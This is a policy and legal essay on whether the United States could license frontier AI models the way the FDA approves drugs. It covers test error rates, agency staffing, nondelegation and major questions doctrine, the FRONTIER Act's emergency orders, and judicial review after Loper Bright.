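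Harm from AI may also spread beyond the people who use it. A dangerous drug mostly injures the people who take it, so a bad approval does damage in proportion to sales, and the FDA can limit the damage by withdrawing the drug. One user with an AI model that helps make a virus could harm millions of people who never used the model. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that similar rules across countries matter much more for AI than for drugs, since a model that one country approves or ignores could cause harm in all of them.

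The regulator would also have to know that a model exists. Drug trials need hospitals, ethics boards and patients, which makes them hard to hide. A training run needs none of these, but it needs a great deal of computing power, so the owners of data centres could report it. There are also few leading developers to monitor. But outsiders can see far less of an AI company than of a bank. American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, who work with hundreds of measurements that each bank reports every quarter.

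The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style rules would work better for particular uses of AI than for general-purpose models. A program that reads mammograms has an obvious measure of success, the number of cancers it finds, and the FDA already regulates AI in medical devices. For general-purpose models, the institute suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. At a minimum, it suggests requiring developers to document how they built the models.

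### Is there a field for the experts to be expert in?

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson objected to the idea on different grounds in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They argue that legislatures create agencies because some problems need specialized knowledge, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. Although its engineers share a core of technical knowledge, judging its use in policing takes different knowledge from judging its use in transport or music, and existing agencies already have most of that knowledge. In their view, an agency in charge of every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and become a "shadow legislator" in place of Congress.

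This is a good argument against a regulator for all algorithms. It is weaker against the 2026 bills, which focus on a few catastrophes such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. No existing agency specializes in all of these, and the methods for testing a model for each of them overlap.

A regulator that refuses a model because of what it can do with viruses also keeps it from hospitals, schools and software companies. The FDA compares a drug's risks with its benefits for one group of patients. An AI regulator doing the same would have to put a value on nearly everything people might do with the model, and no scientific training prepares anyone for that. It could avoid the problem by ignoring benefits and applying a fixed limit on risk, but someone would have to choose the limit.

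### What an imperfect test would do

The choice of a limit matters because every test produces some errors. Suppose companies release 40 frontier models a year and 2 of them are dangerous. The regulator's test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. In an average year it stops 1.8 dangerous models (90% of 2) and lets 0.2 through. It also blocks 1.9 safe models (5% of 38).

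Because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones, slightly more than half of the models the regulator blocks are safe, even though the test is right far more often than it is wrong. A dangerous model gets through about once every five years. That may be a good record if "dangerous" means useful to fraudsters, but it is a terrible one if it means able to start an epidemic.

The regulator could make the test stricter, for example by lowering the highest ratio allowed in the virus trial from 2 to 1.5. The stricter test would catch more dangerous models but also wrongly flag more safe ones. The table adds a laxer and a stricter version of the test, with invented error rates.

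| Version of the test | Dangerous models stopped per year | Dangerous models released per year | Safe models blocked per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laxer: catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Original: catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Stricter: catches 99%, wrongly flags 20% | 1.98 | 0.02 | 7.6 |

Compared with the original test, the stricter one stops 0.18 more dangerous models a year and blocks 5.7 more safe ones, or about 32 safe models for each dangerous one. The stricter test is worth having if releasing a dangerous model is more than 32 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Engineers can estimate the error rates, but whether releasing a dangerous model is that much worse is a question of risk tolerance. Only a more accurate test would reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

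*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a follow-up to Thierer and Chilson's article, argues that regulators are reliably too strict because the public blames them for accidents but rarely for delays. Its main example is beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart disease. The FDA approved the first one, propranolol, three years after European regulators did, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that these delays caused thousands of deaths a year. It adds that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model is often obsolete in 10 to 15 months.

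The comparison of years with months is a little unfair, since research and trials, rather than the FDA's decision, take up most of those years. Delay may also do less harm with AI. Patients who needed the first beta blocker had no similar drug to take instead, whereas someone waiting for a blocked model can usually use last year's. Still, a three-month review would take up a large part of a model's commercial life, and the bias towards refusal seems real.

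The worked example assumes that the regulator knows its error rates, which are much harder to measure for AI than for drugs. If two dangerous models appeared each year, it would take a decade to collect 20. If the test had caught 18 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anything from 68% to 99%. The regulator would learn about the two it missed only if they did visible harm. Researchers can build dangerous models on purpose and see whether the test catches them, but these may be easier to catch than other dangerous models.

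### Do good enough tests exist?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, then its most capable public model, days after its launch. Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same thing and that officials had shown almost none of their evidence. The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. The government had used a power close to the FDA's power to refuse approval, but without an agreed endpoint or a published trial, so outsiders could not tell whether the decision was right.

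Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the idea of IVOs, objects in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) to simply giving CAISI the money to test models, because "the tests don't exist yet". Red-teamers can learn a lot about a model, she writes, but they can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. The best independent work comes from a few small organizations, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access the companies allow them. A law that made developers hire private verifiers, she argues, would create a market for better tests and attract talent and investment.

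Hadfield has a stake in the idea, but the argument about money is plausible, and the FDA's history gives it some support. But the missing tests are just as much of a problem for a private verifier. Until they exist, an IVO can report what it looked for and found, but its approval can't mean what the FDA's does. The government must also decide which verifiers have adequate methods, and an official who could not design a good test for dangerous biological knowledge would struggle to recognize one.

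### Can the government recruit the experts?

The obvious place to find such officials is CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is very small. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put its funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million, including part of a loan. IFP estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's own AI plan. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. None of these figures includes the cost of licensing models, which nobody has yet asked CAISI to do.

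Pay is another obstacle. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000, a fraction of what even a median AI specialist earns in industry. But IFP points out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, has flexible hiring powers and relatively high pay, and some experts will accept less money for work they think important. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay specialists above the normal scale. The July FRONTIER Act contained neither provision, even though it would have given a new Under Secretary 180 days to write most of the rules.

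CAISI's leadership was unstable in 2026, and money does not explain why. In April the administration hired a director, Collin Burns, who was out within days. Sources told The Washington Post that officials had pushed him out over his past work at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI safety, left at around the same time. In October the administration was planning to move three more senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on September 30, describes six teams, including ones for cyber and for chemical and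 biological risks, but none of the six was hiring.

If a director can lose the job over experience at a leading AI company, the government is ruling out many of the people who know most about frontier models. Officials' ties to the industry are a legitimate concern, but CAISI can't easily train replacements from scratch. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and according to ABC News, Congress began asking why in August. The FDA's judgments are useful to doctors, and outside scientists can catch its mistakes, in large part because it publishes its reviews.

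The British institute shows that a government can do better at hiring. It was founded in 2023, and its early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the institute's budget as a share of total government spending. But Britain set the institute up as a research body without the power to block a release. Researchers who enjoy studying models may be less keen to process applications and defend refusals in court, so the institute's success does not prove that a licensing agency could hire as well.

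Congress could at least make CAISI more secure by establishing it in statute, since it now exists only by executive decision. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Obernolte that would do this and authorize the centre's funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Building up to approval

Carpenter and Ezell do not think that these problems rule out approval regulation for good. The FDA took most of a century to reach its present form. A 1906 law let the federal government act against bad drugs already on sale, but gave it no power to keep new ones off the market. Congress added a safety review in 1938, after a liquid medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in other countries, Congress also required proof that drugs work.

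A government following this pattern would begin with lighter rules and learn from them. Developers would register their models, report test results and disclose serious incidents. Officials would find out which definitions work in practice, and researchers would gradually agree on standard tests. Different countries could try different rules, and lenient rules would not necessarily displace strict ones. European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA but later moved towards its standards, and many observers now consider them stricter.

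A regulator could also gain the power to refuse approval one danger at a time. It could require approval where a reasonable endpoint exists, as in the virus trial, and rely on reporting for dangers that nobody can yet measure. This would leave gaps, and companies might concentrate on passing the tests required for approval. But it would create the incentive that the AI Now Institute values without implying that officials can certify a model as safe in general.

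One serious problem with learning gradually, according to Carpenter and Ezell, is that the worst AI risks, if they materialize, may create conditions that are hard to escape. The elixir sulfanilamide disaster was small enough that Congress could respond the following year. Someone who expects the first AI disaster to be far larger has reason to want regulators to have the power to refuse approval now, even though the tests are poor and many safe models will be blocked.

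## How much can Congress leave the regulator to decide?

Congress would have to give an agency the power to refuse to approve a model, even over a single danger, and leave it some of the choices. Expertise and speed are good reasons to delegate, but legislators also use vague wording to reach agreement. Senators who would never agree on a ratio of 1.5 or 2.5 in the virus trial might all vote for "unreasonable risk". Vague wording also helps them avoid blame, as Schoenbrod has long argued. A senator who voted for the phrase can later attack the agency for blocking a popular model, or for approving one that did harm.

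The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving it away. In practice the doctrine permits broad delegation, because a statute need only contain an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, a phrase from a 1928 tariff case. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court restated the test as requiring Congress to make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to a Harvard Law Review article on the case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Court has since upheld instructions as loose as regulating broadcasting in the "public interest".

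### The challenge that failed in 2025

*Consumers' Research* concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 makes telecommunications companies pay into the fund but sets no rate. Every three months a private non-profit company estimates what the subsidies will cost, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the percentage of revenue that companies owe.

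The advocacy group Consumers' Research sued, arguing that the statute put no objective limit on the amount raised and let the FCC redefine what the money was for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. It also argued that the payments were taxes, which called for a stricter test. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the group on the unusual theory that Congress's grant to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private company were unlawful together, even if each might be lawful alone. The court called this a "double-layered delegation", according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation.

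The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by 6 votes to 3. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion applied the ordinary test and found much of the necessary limit in the word "sufficient". As Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025) explains, the FCC may collect only what is sufficient to support the programmes. Kagan declined to require a numerical cap, partly because an absurdly high one would meet that requirement without restraining anyone.

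Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, dissented. They wanted Congress to set the rate itself, or at least cap it. In a 2019 dissent, Gorsuch had proposed a stricter test for delegations, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would find facts and fill in details. Four Justices showed interest in reviving the nondelegation doctrine that year, but only three dissented in 2025. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote that courts had already eased the problem by reading agencies' statutes more strictly.

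The FRONTIER Act would easily pass the majority's test. It uses the same word, requiring the Under Secretary to charge large developers registration fees "sufficient" to cover the cost of running the register. This limit is tighter than the one the Court accepted, because the cost of keeping a register is much easier to check than the cost of universal telephone service.

### Major questions

The major questions doctrine is a more serious obstacle for an AI regulator than the intelligible-principle test. A statute fails that test if Congress clearly granted a power but gave no guidance on using it, whereas under the major questions doctrine the court doubts that Congress granted the power at all.

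The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". For decades the agency had taken this to mean equipment and practices that made a plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it decided that the best system included generating less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and solar. The agency projected that coal's share of the country's electricity would fall from 38% to 27% by 2030.

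The Court ruled against the agency by 6 to 3. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed in his opinion that the EPA had found a sweeping new power in an old and little-used provision, and that Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected similar programmes. An agency in that position must show clear authorization from Congress. Kagan replied in her dissent that Congress uses broad words deliberately, because it knows it can't foresee every problem.

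In 2023 the Court used the doctrine to block the cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt. Justice Amy Coney Barrett defended the doctrine in that case as common sense. She argued that parents who hand a babysitter a credit card and say "make sure the kids have fun" have not agreed to an overnight trip to an amusement park, even though the trip is fun.

*Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026) concerned similar statutory language. President Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from Canada, Mexico, China and many other countries under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president "regulate" importation in an emergency. The Court held that those words don't authorize tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). The vote was again 6 to 3, but the majority divided over the reasoning. Three conservative Justices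 relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough (King, Farah and Clark, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*, 2026).

Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the majority as sharply fractured over the major questions doctrine. The split does little to help an agency that relies only on an old statute granting it little explicit authority, because three Justices would demand a clear statement from Congress and three more may read the statute narrowly without requiring one.

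### Could an existing agency license models?

Suppose Congress passes no new law and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts alone, issuing a rule that it is unfair to release a frontier model without the agency's approval. The FTC's main statute, which dates from 1914, forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

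An epidemic would certainly be a substantial injury, but the rule has nearly every feature that troubled the Court in *West Virginia*. The statute's wording is old, the FTC has never claimed a general power to license software, and the industry is enormous. Congress has also considered bills for federal review of models and not passed them. Each failed bill gives the companies' lawyers more evidence that Congress withheld the power, so introducing a licensing bill carries some risk for anyone who hopes an agency will act without one. The FTC would be much safer suing a company that had lied about its safety tests, which is the kind of case it has always brought.

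The Commerce Department has a better statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 expressly lets it require licences before companies send sensitive technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals in the United States. A model offered to the whole internet reaches foreigners immediately, so an export licence could work almost like a licence to release. Kavanaugh has also written that the major questions doctrine does not ordinarily apply to national security or foreign policy. However, a company could offer its model only to verified Americans. The department would then have to explain how a law about exports let it judge whether the model was safe for them, much as a president would have to explain how the word "regulate" authorised tariffs.

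A new act could settle the matter in one sentence by granting the power explicitly. According to a summary from Lori Trahan's office, the July FRONTIER Act's clause on emergency orders expressly covers a model's development, deployment and internal use. That wording would make it hard to argue that Congress had hidden the power in an obscure clause.

But express authority covers only what the statute specifies. An Under Secretary who used the FRONTIER Act's rules on safety frameworks to create a licensing system would face the same objection as the FTC. Similarly, the SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities might not authorize the ban on fully automated AI research that Hashim and colleagues see in them. The draft uses the word "bounds", and a court might well agree that CAISI could require a slow rate of growth but doubt that a "bound" can be zero. If the sponsors want CAISI to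 be able to ban such research, they would be wise to use the word "prohibit" in the bill.

### What the FRONTIER Act leaves open

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Under Secretary 180 days to finish three sets of rules. The first sets minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. The text specifies the subjects of these requirements, including how a company sets its risk thresholds, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the weights from theft. It does not specify how demanding the requirements should be.

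In the virus example, the Under Secretary could surely require every framework to explain how the company arrived at its limit, but it is doubtful that the rule could also forbid limits above two. The bill refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", and its sponsors describe the rulemaking power as narrow. But "minimum requirements" is a natural phrase for a cap on risk. Judges would now decide this themselves. Hashim and colleagues say the November revision contains no binding federal safety standards. That makes the narrower reading more likely.

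The second set of rules governs independent verification organizations. Congress decided that they must be independent of the AI industry and listed grounds for revoking their licences. The Under Secretary would decide what independence requires, which methods are good enough and when a developer must correct a fault.

The bill itself sets the underlying standard. An IVO judges whether a company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to an accident that kills 1,000 people, so the expected toll is 10 deaths. If it is also likely to save 50 lives by speeding up drug research, it seems to pass.

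The definition doesn't specify whether a company's profits count as a benefit, or whether a tiny chance of a million deaths deserves extra weight. Congress decided that benefits matter but left the Under Secretary and the IVOs to decide how much they are worth. That is a lot to leave open, though it is probably lawful under the majority's test. Gorsuch might say that Congress hadn't made the policy decision.

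The third set of rules defines which changes to a model or a framework are new enough to trigger further duties. For models, Congress gave examples, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. But it defined a substantial modification as a significant change that "necessitates" a risk assessment, which is nearly circular because the definition is supposed to establish when an assessment is required. The Under Secretary's criteria would therefore almost entirely determine which changes count.

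If the first rule missed its deadline, large developers would still have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment. But no developer would need an IVO until the Under Secretary had licensed one. An Under Secretary who was slow or disliked the system could therefore postpone the bill's strongest check indefinitely without breaking any rule on developers' conduct.

Congress itself set the numerical thresholds that decide whom the bill covers. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and may raise but not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude others, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware.

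Those instructions can call for a change that the power doesn't allow. Better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. An Under Secretary who found that a model trained with half the computation could help make a virus would have to publish that finding and leave the threshold where it was. This limit is probably meant to assure small companies that no official can bring them under the law without a vote in Congress. That is a respectable reason, but the limit makes the threshold harder to lower than to raise, and lowering it matters more for safety.

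The last of these powers is licensing IVOs. Congress listed what the Under Secretary must find before granting a licence, but the Under Secretary would decide how many to license and how strict the standard should be. This power seems to survive in the November revision, which keeps IVOs. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised that the full text would follow, and the comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not show whether the 180-day deadlines and the one-way thresholds remain.

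### One duty, written three ways

Congress could write the duty in the virus example in at least three ways:

1. "No developer may release a frontier model if untrained people who use it complete the test steps more than twice as often as people who use only a search engine."
2. "No developer may release a frontier model that gives untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon. The agency shall define substantial help by rule."
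3. "No developer may release a frontier model that gives untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon. A ratio above two is substantial help, unless the agency by rule adopts another number or another measure and explains why it better prevents such weapons."

If 4% of people succeed with a search engine and 10% succeed with the model, the ratio is 2.5. All three versions could then stop the release, though the second would do so only if the agency had finished its rule and set a low enough limit. Suppose that three years later search engines have improved, and 15% succeed without the model and 27% with it. The ratio has fallen to 1.8, even though the model now helps an extra 12 people in every hundred succeed, up from 6.

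Under the first version, the new model is legal until Congress amends the statute. Under the second, the agency can switch to a better measure. The third also allows this, but only because the draft uses the words "another measure". If the words were "another number", the agency could lower the ratio but would still have to use a ratio.

Under the first version, members of Congress choose the limit, so voters could hold them responsible for it. Under the second, members can say that they voted against dangerous models and that the agency chose the details. Under the third, Congress is responsible for the ratio of two, and the agency is responsible for any departure from it, with its reasons on record. If the agency does nothing, a limit still applies, which is a considerable advantage when rules arrive late.

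Congress used this third form in the 1980 Superfund law on hazardous waste, which made companies report spills of one pound or more of many substances until the EPA set a different amount. The agency has since raised the amount for many of them, in some cases to 5,000 pounds. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds have the same structure, except that the agency can move them in only one direction. For a limit on danger, a default that the agency can move in both directions seems the best of the three forms, provided that Congress can agree on a starting number.

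### Handing power to private bodies

IVOs and industry self-regulators raise a separate constitutional problem because their staff are not government officials. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners' representatives, set hours and wages for the whole industry. Companies that had not agreed would have had to follow their competitors' decisions. Four years later, the Court upheld a revised coal law under which boards of producers only proposed prices, and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

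The Court upheld the private company's role in *Consumers' Research* for the same reason. The FCC kept all decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that courts should recognize a separate doctrine about private bodies, but no other Justice joined her opinion.

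IVOs would mostly stay within this limit. They would assess and report, as auditors of listed companies do, and only the Commerce Secretary could halt a model. But the July bill requires rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action". If those rules made a developer carry out whatever its IVO recommended, a private firm would be giving binding orders that no official had approved. A right of appeal to the Under Secretary before the order took effect would probably fix this.

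Congress would need to take more care with a self-regulator modelled on FINRA, the brokers' organization, because it would write rules for every developer and punish developers that broke them. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, and the FTC could reject a rule only if it was inconsistent with the statute. The Fifth Circuit held the law unconstitutional in 2022 because it left the private authority in charge. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC change the authority's rules and write its own, and another appeals court then upheld the amended law. An AI self-regulator would need a supervisor with similar powers and enough experts to use them.

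Punishment is harder to delegate to a self-regulator, because government review takes time. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court objected that expelling a broker could destroy the firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. An AI self-regulator that ordered a company to withdraw its only model would invite the same objection. It could ask the Commerce Secretary to issue the order instead, but then a dangerous model would stay in use until the Secretary acted.

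## How would courts review the regulator's decisions after Loper Bright?

A developer would almost certainly sue if the Commerce Secretary ordered it to withdraw its only model. The judge would face questions about what the statute means and what the model can do. Before Loper Bright in 2024, courts often deferred to the agency on both. They now decide for themselves what a statute means, so much depends on whether the dispute is about the statute's meaning or the model's capabilities.

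### From Chevron to Loper Bright

The old rule came from a dispute over factory permits. The Clean Air Act required companies to get a permit before building or altering a major "stationary source" of pollution. In 1981 the EPA decided that a whole plant could count as one source, so a company could replace a boiler without a permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise significantly. An environmental group argued that each boiler was a source.

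In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court set out a two-step test for reviewing an agency's reading of a statute. A court first asked whether Congress had answered the precise question, and if it had, that answer was final. At the second step, where the EPA won, the court accepted any reasonable agency reading of a silent or ambiguous statute, even one the judges would not have chosen themselves.

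According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule rested on the assumptions that Congress meant agencies to resolve the ambiguities it left in statutes, that agencies know their subjects better than judges do, and that agencies have a better claim to make policy because they are politically accountable.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* concerned who pays for observers on herring boats. A federal fisheries agency can require boats to carry these observers, who monitor the catch. The statute specifies who pays in certain fisheries but does not mention Atlantic herring. In 2020 the agency told many herring boats to pay, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. Fishing companies sued and lost in two appeals courts.

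When the Supreme Court heard the case in January 2024, Justice Kagan imagined Congress passing a statute on AI, a subject where it "can hardly see a week in the future". The statute would inevitably have gaps, including many that Congress had not expressly told an agency to fill. Kagan asked whether Congress would want judges to fill them, given how little judges know about AI.

The Court overruled *Chevron* by 6 votes to 3. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. The Act requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". The majority did not rule on the companies' constitutional arguments. Congress could therefore try to restore deference to agencies, generally or only in an AI statute, although a company would ask the Court to decide those arguments.

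The Court also left open who should pay for the observers. In July 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island interpreted the statute without deferring to the agency and still upheld its rule.

### What judges still leave to agencies

Roberts partly answers Kagan's question in his opinion by recognizing that the best reading of a statute is sometimes that Congress gave the agency discretion. Congress may tell an agency to define a term, or use a word such as "appropriate" that leaves room for judgment. A court then decides how much discretion the agency has and whether the agency reasoned properly within those limits.

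If Congress told the agency to define by rule what counts as "substantial help" in making a biological weapon, a court would probably accept any well-reasoned ratio. If Congress used the same phrase without saying who should define it, a judge might well decide what it meant, or at least how broadly the agency could interpret it.

An agency with no such grant can still persuade a court. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a Texas packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights they spent waiting for fire alarms. The Court held that the views of the official who administered the wage law did not bind judges but deserved weight, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent they were. A court might give a good deal of weight to a careful interpretation that the Commerce Department had published and kept to for years. It would give much less to one that the department wrote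 to defend an order it had just issued.

The leading case on how courts review an agency's findings of fact and choices of policy is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, because manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could detach. The Court found the decision arbitrary because the agency had never explained why it did not require airbags instead. Under *State Farm*, judges ask whether an agency considered the important aspects of a problem and gave an explanation that fits the evidence, and they are not supposed to ask whether they would have made the same choice.

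The Court applied this kind of restraint in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court ruled that the study needed more detail on the effects on distant oil wells and refineries. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Writing for the majority, Justice Kavanaugh distinguished the case from *Loper Bright* because deciding how much detail a study needs involves scientific and predictive judgment, for which courts should give the agency substantial deference.

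An AI developer could reply that the law in *Seven County* only required the government to study a project, whereas an emergency order can shut down a business. *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) may therefore help the regulator more. In that case, which concerned nuclear waste storage, the Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

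### How an emergency order would reach a court

Suppose the Commerce Secretary wants to suspend the model in the virus example after outside researchers raise its ratio to 3. The July House text of the FRONTIER Act sets out the procedure in detail.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this by explaining in writing why there is no time for it given the danger. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

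The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. An official the Secretary chooses may run the hearing, but the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must let the developer see all the information behind it. This disclosure requirement makes no exception for classified intelligence, which may be the best evidence that someone is trying to make a weapon.

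A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model off the market longer, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. Anyone who violates an order that binds them faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation is punishable by up to 10 years in prison.

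Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review the order, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Apart from some constitutional claims, the developer could not sue until the order became final. If it asked for a hearing on day 10, the Secretary could decide on day 40 and issue the final order on day 45. The court would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit, but the suspension would continue in the meantime. Judges can normally pause an order if a challenge seems likely to succeed and waiting would do serious harm. The bill seems to rule this out, because it allows a pause only if the court finds the order arbitrary or unlawful.

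A Secretary could also avoid most judicial review by letting the provisional order lapse. The developer would have lost up to 45 days of sales, perhaps at the launch of a major product, and without a final order it could bring only a constitutional claim. The bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts, so a Secretary could do this only once for each danger. Congress could fix this problem by letting developers sue over lapsed orders.

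The November revision may have changed these details. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not cover the revision's deadlines or its limits on judicial review.

### What the judge would decide

If the Secretary issued a final order and the developer sued, the judge could set the order aside under the July text only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The last phrase lets the developer raise questions about the meaning of the act, which the judge would decide afresh. On the other grounds, the judge would be expected to show restraint in second-guessing the Secretary.

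| What the developer disputes | What the judge would decide afresh | What the judge would review with restraint |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too small for the act to cover | Whether computation used to create training data counts towards 10²⁶ operations | The department's estimate of the operations used |
| The danger is not imminent | What "imminent catastrophic risk" means | How soon someone could use the model to make a virus |
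| The model's help is already publicly available | Whether facts scattered across hundreds of papers are "publicly available" | Whether those papers contain the same help |
| The trial was too small | Nothing, unless the act sets a minimum | Whether 100 people were enough |
| The Secretary skipped the required technical assessment | Whether the act required one | How well the department carried it out |
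| A ban on biology questions would have been enough | Whether the act allows a partial restriction | Whether the Secretary had good reasons to reject it |

The dispute over imminence would probably matter most. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The developer would argue that an attack must be likely within days or weeks. The Secretary would reply that only the risk has to be present, and that it exists as soon as the public can use the model. The Secretary's reading fits the definition better. But it would make nearly every catastrophic risk from a released model imminent, and judges are reluctant to adopt a reading that leaves a word with no effect.

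Under *Chevron*, the Secretary might have won with either reading. Now the D.C. Circuit could choose one and settle, for every later case, whether the power is for rare emergencies or regular use. The July bill requires the Under Secretary to write criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model, but it does not expressly authorize anyone to define "imminent". If Congress wants the department to decide how close a danger must be, it should add that authority to the bill.

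The developer's best argument may be that the Secretary ignored a milder remedy. The bill allows orders that restrict only particular uses or users. If the Secretary's written finding did not discuss blocking biology questions, the case would resemble *State Farm*, where the agency failed to consider requiring airbags. A judge could then set the order aside even if the model was dangerous.

An agency that loses for this reason can normally write a better explanation and try again. That might be impossible under the July text, because the Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in effect, and a new provisional order requires materially different facts. The court might avoid the problem by leaving the order in force while the Secretary corrected the explanation, as judges in Washington sometimes do. It would be safer for Congress to say expressly that the Secretary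 may reissue an order.

The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has already published methods that bear on the danger. This rule is flawed because publishing good test methods would give developers another ground for a lawsuit, while publishing none would let the department avoid the requirement.

All of this protects the company that makes the model. If the Secretary refused to suspend a model, a citizen who thought it was dangerous probably couldn't challenge that refusal in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, because it had approved them only for medical purposes. The Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The July bill does not create an exception for emergency orders.

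### Late challenges and jury trials

A company could also challenge a rule years after the agency issued it. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees. People normally have six years to challenge a federal rule. The Supreme Court held that the six years begin when the rule first injures the person suing, so the truck stop had sued in time. In August 2025 a federal judge found the rule unlawful but left it in place pending an appeal.

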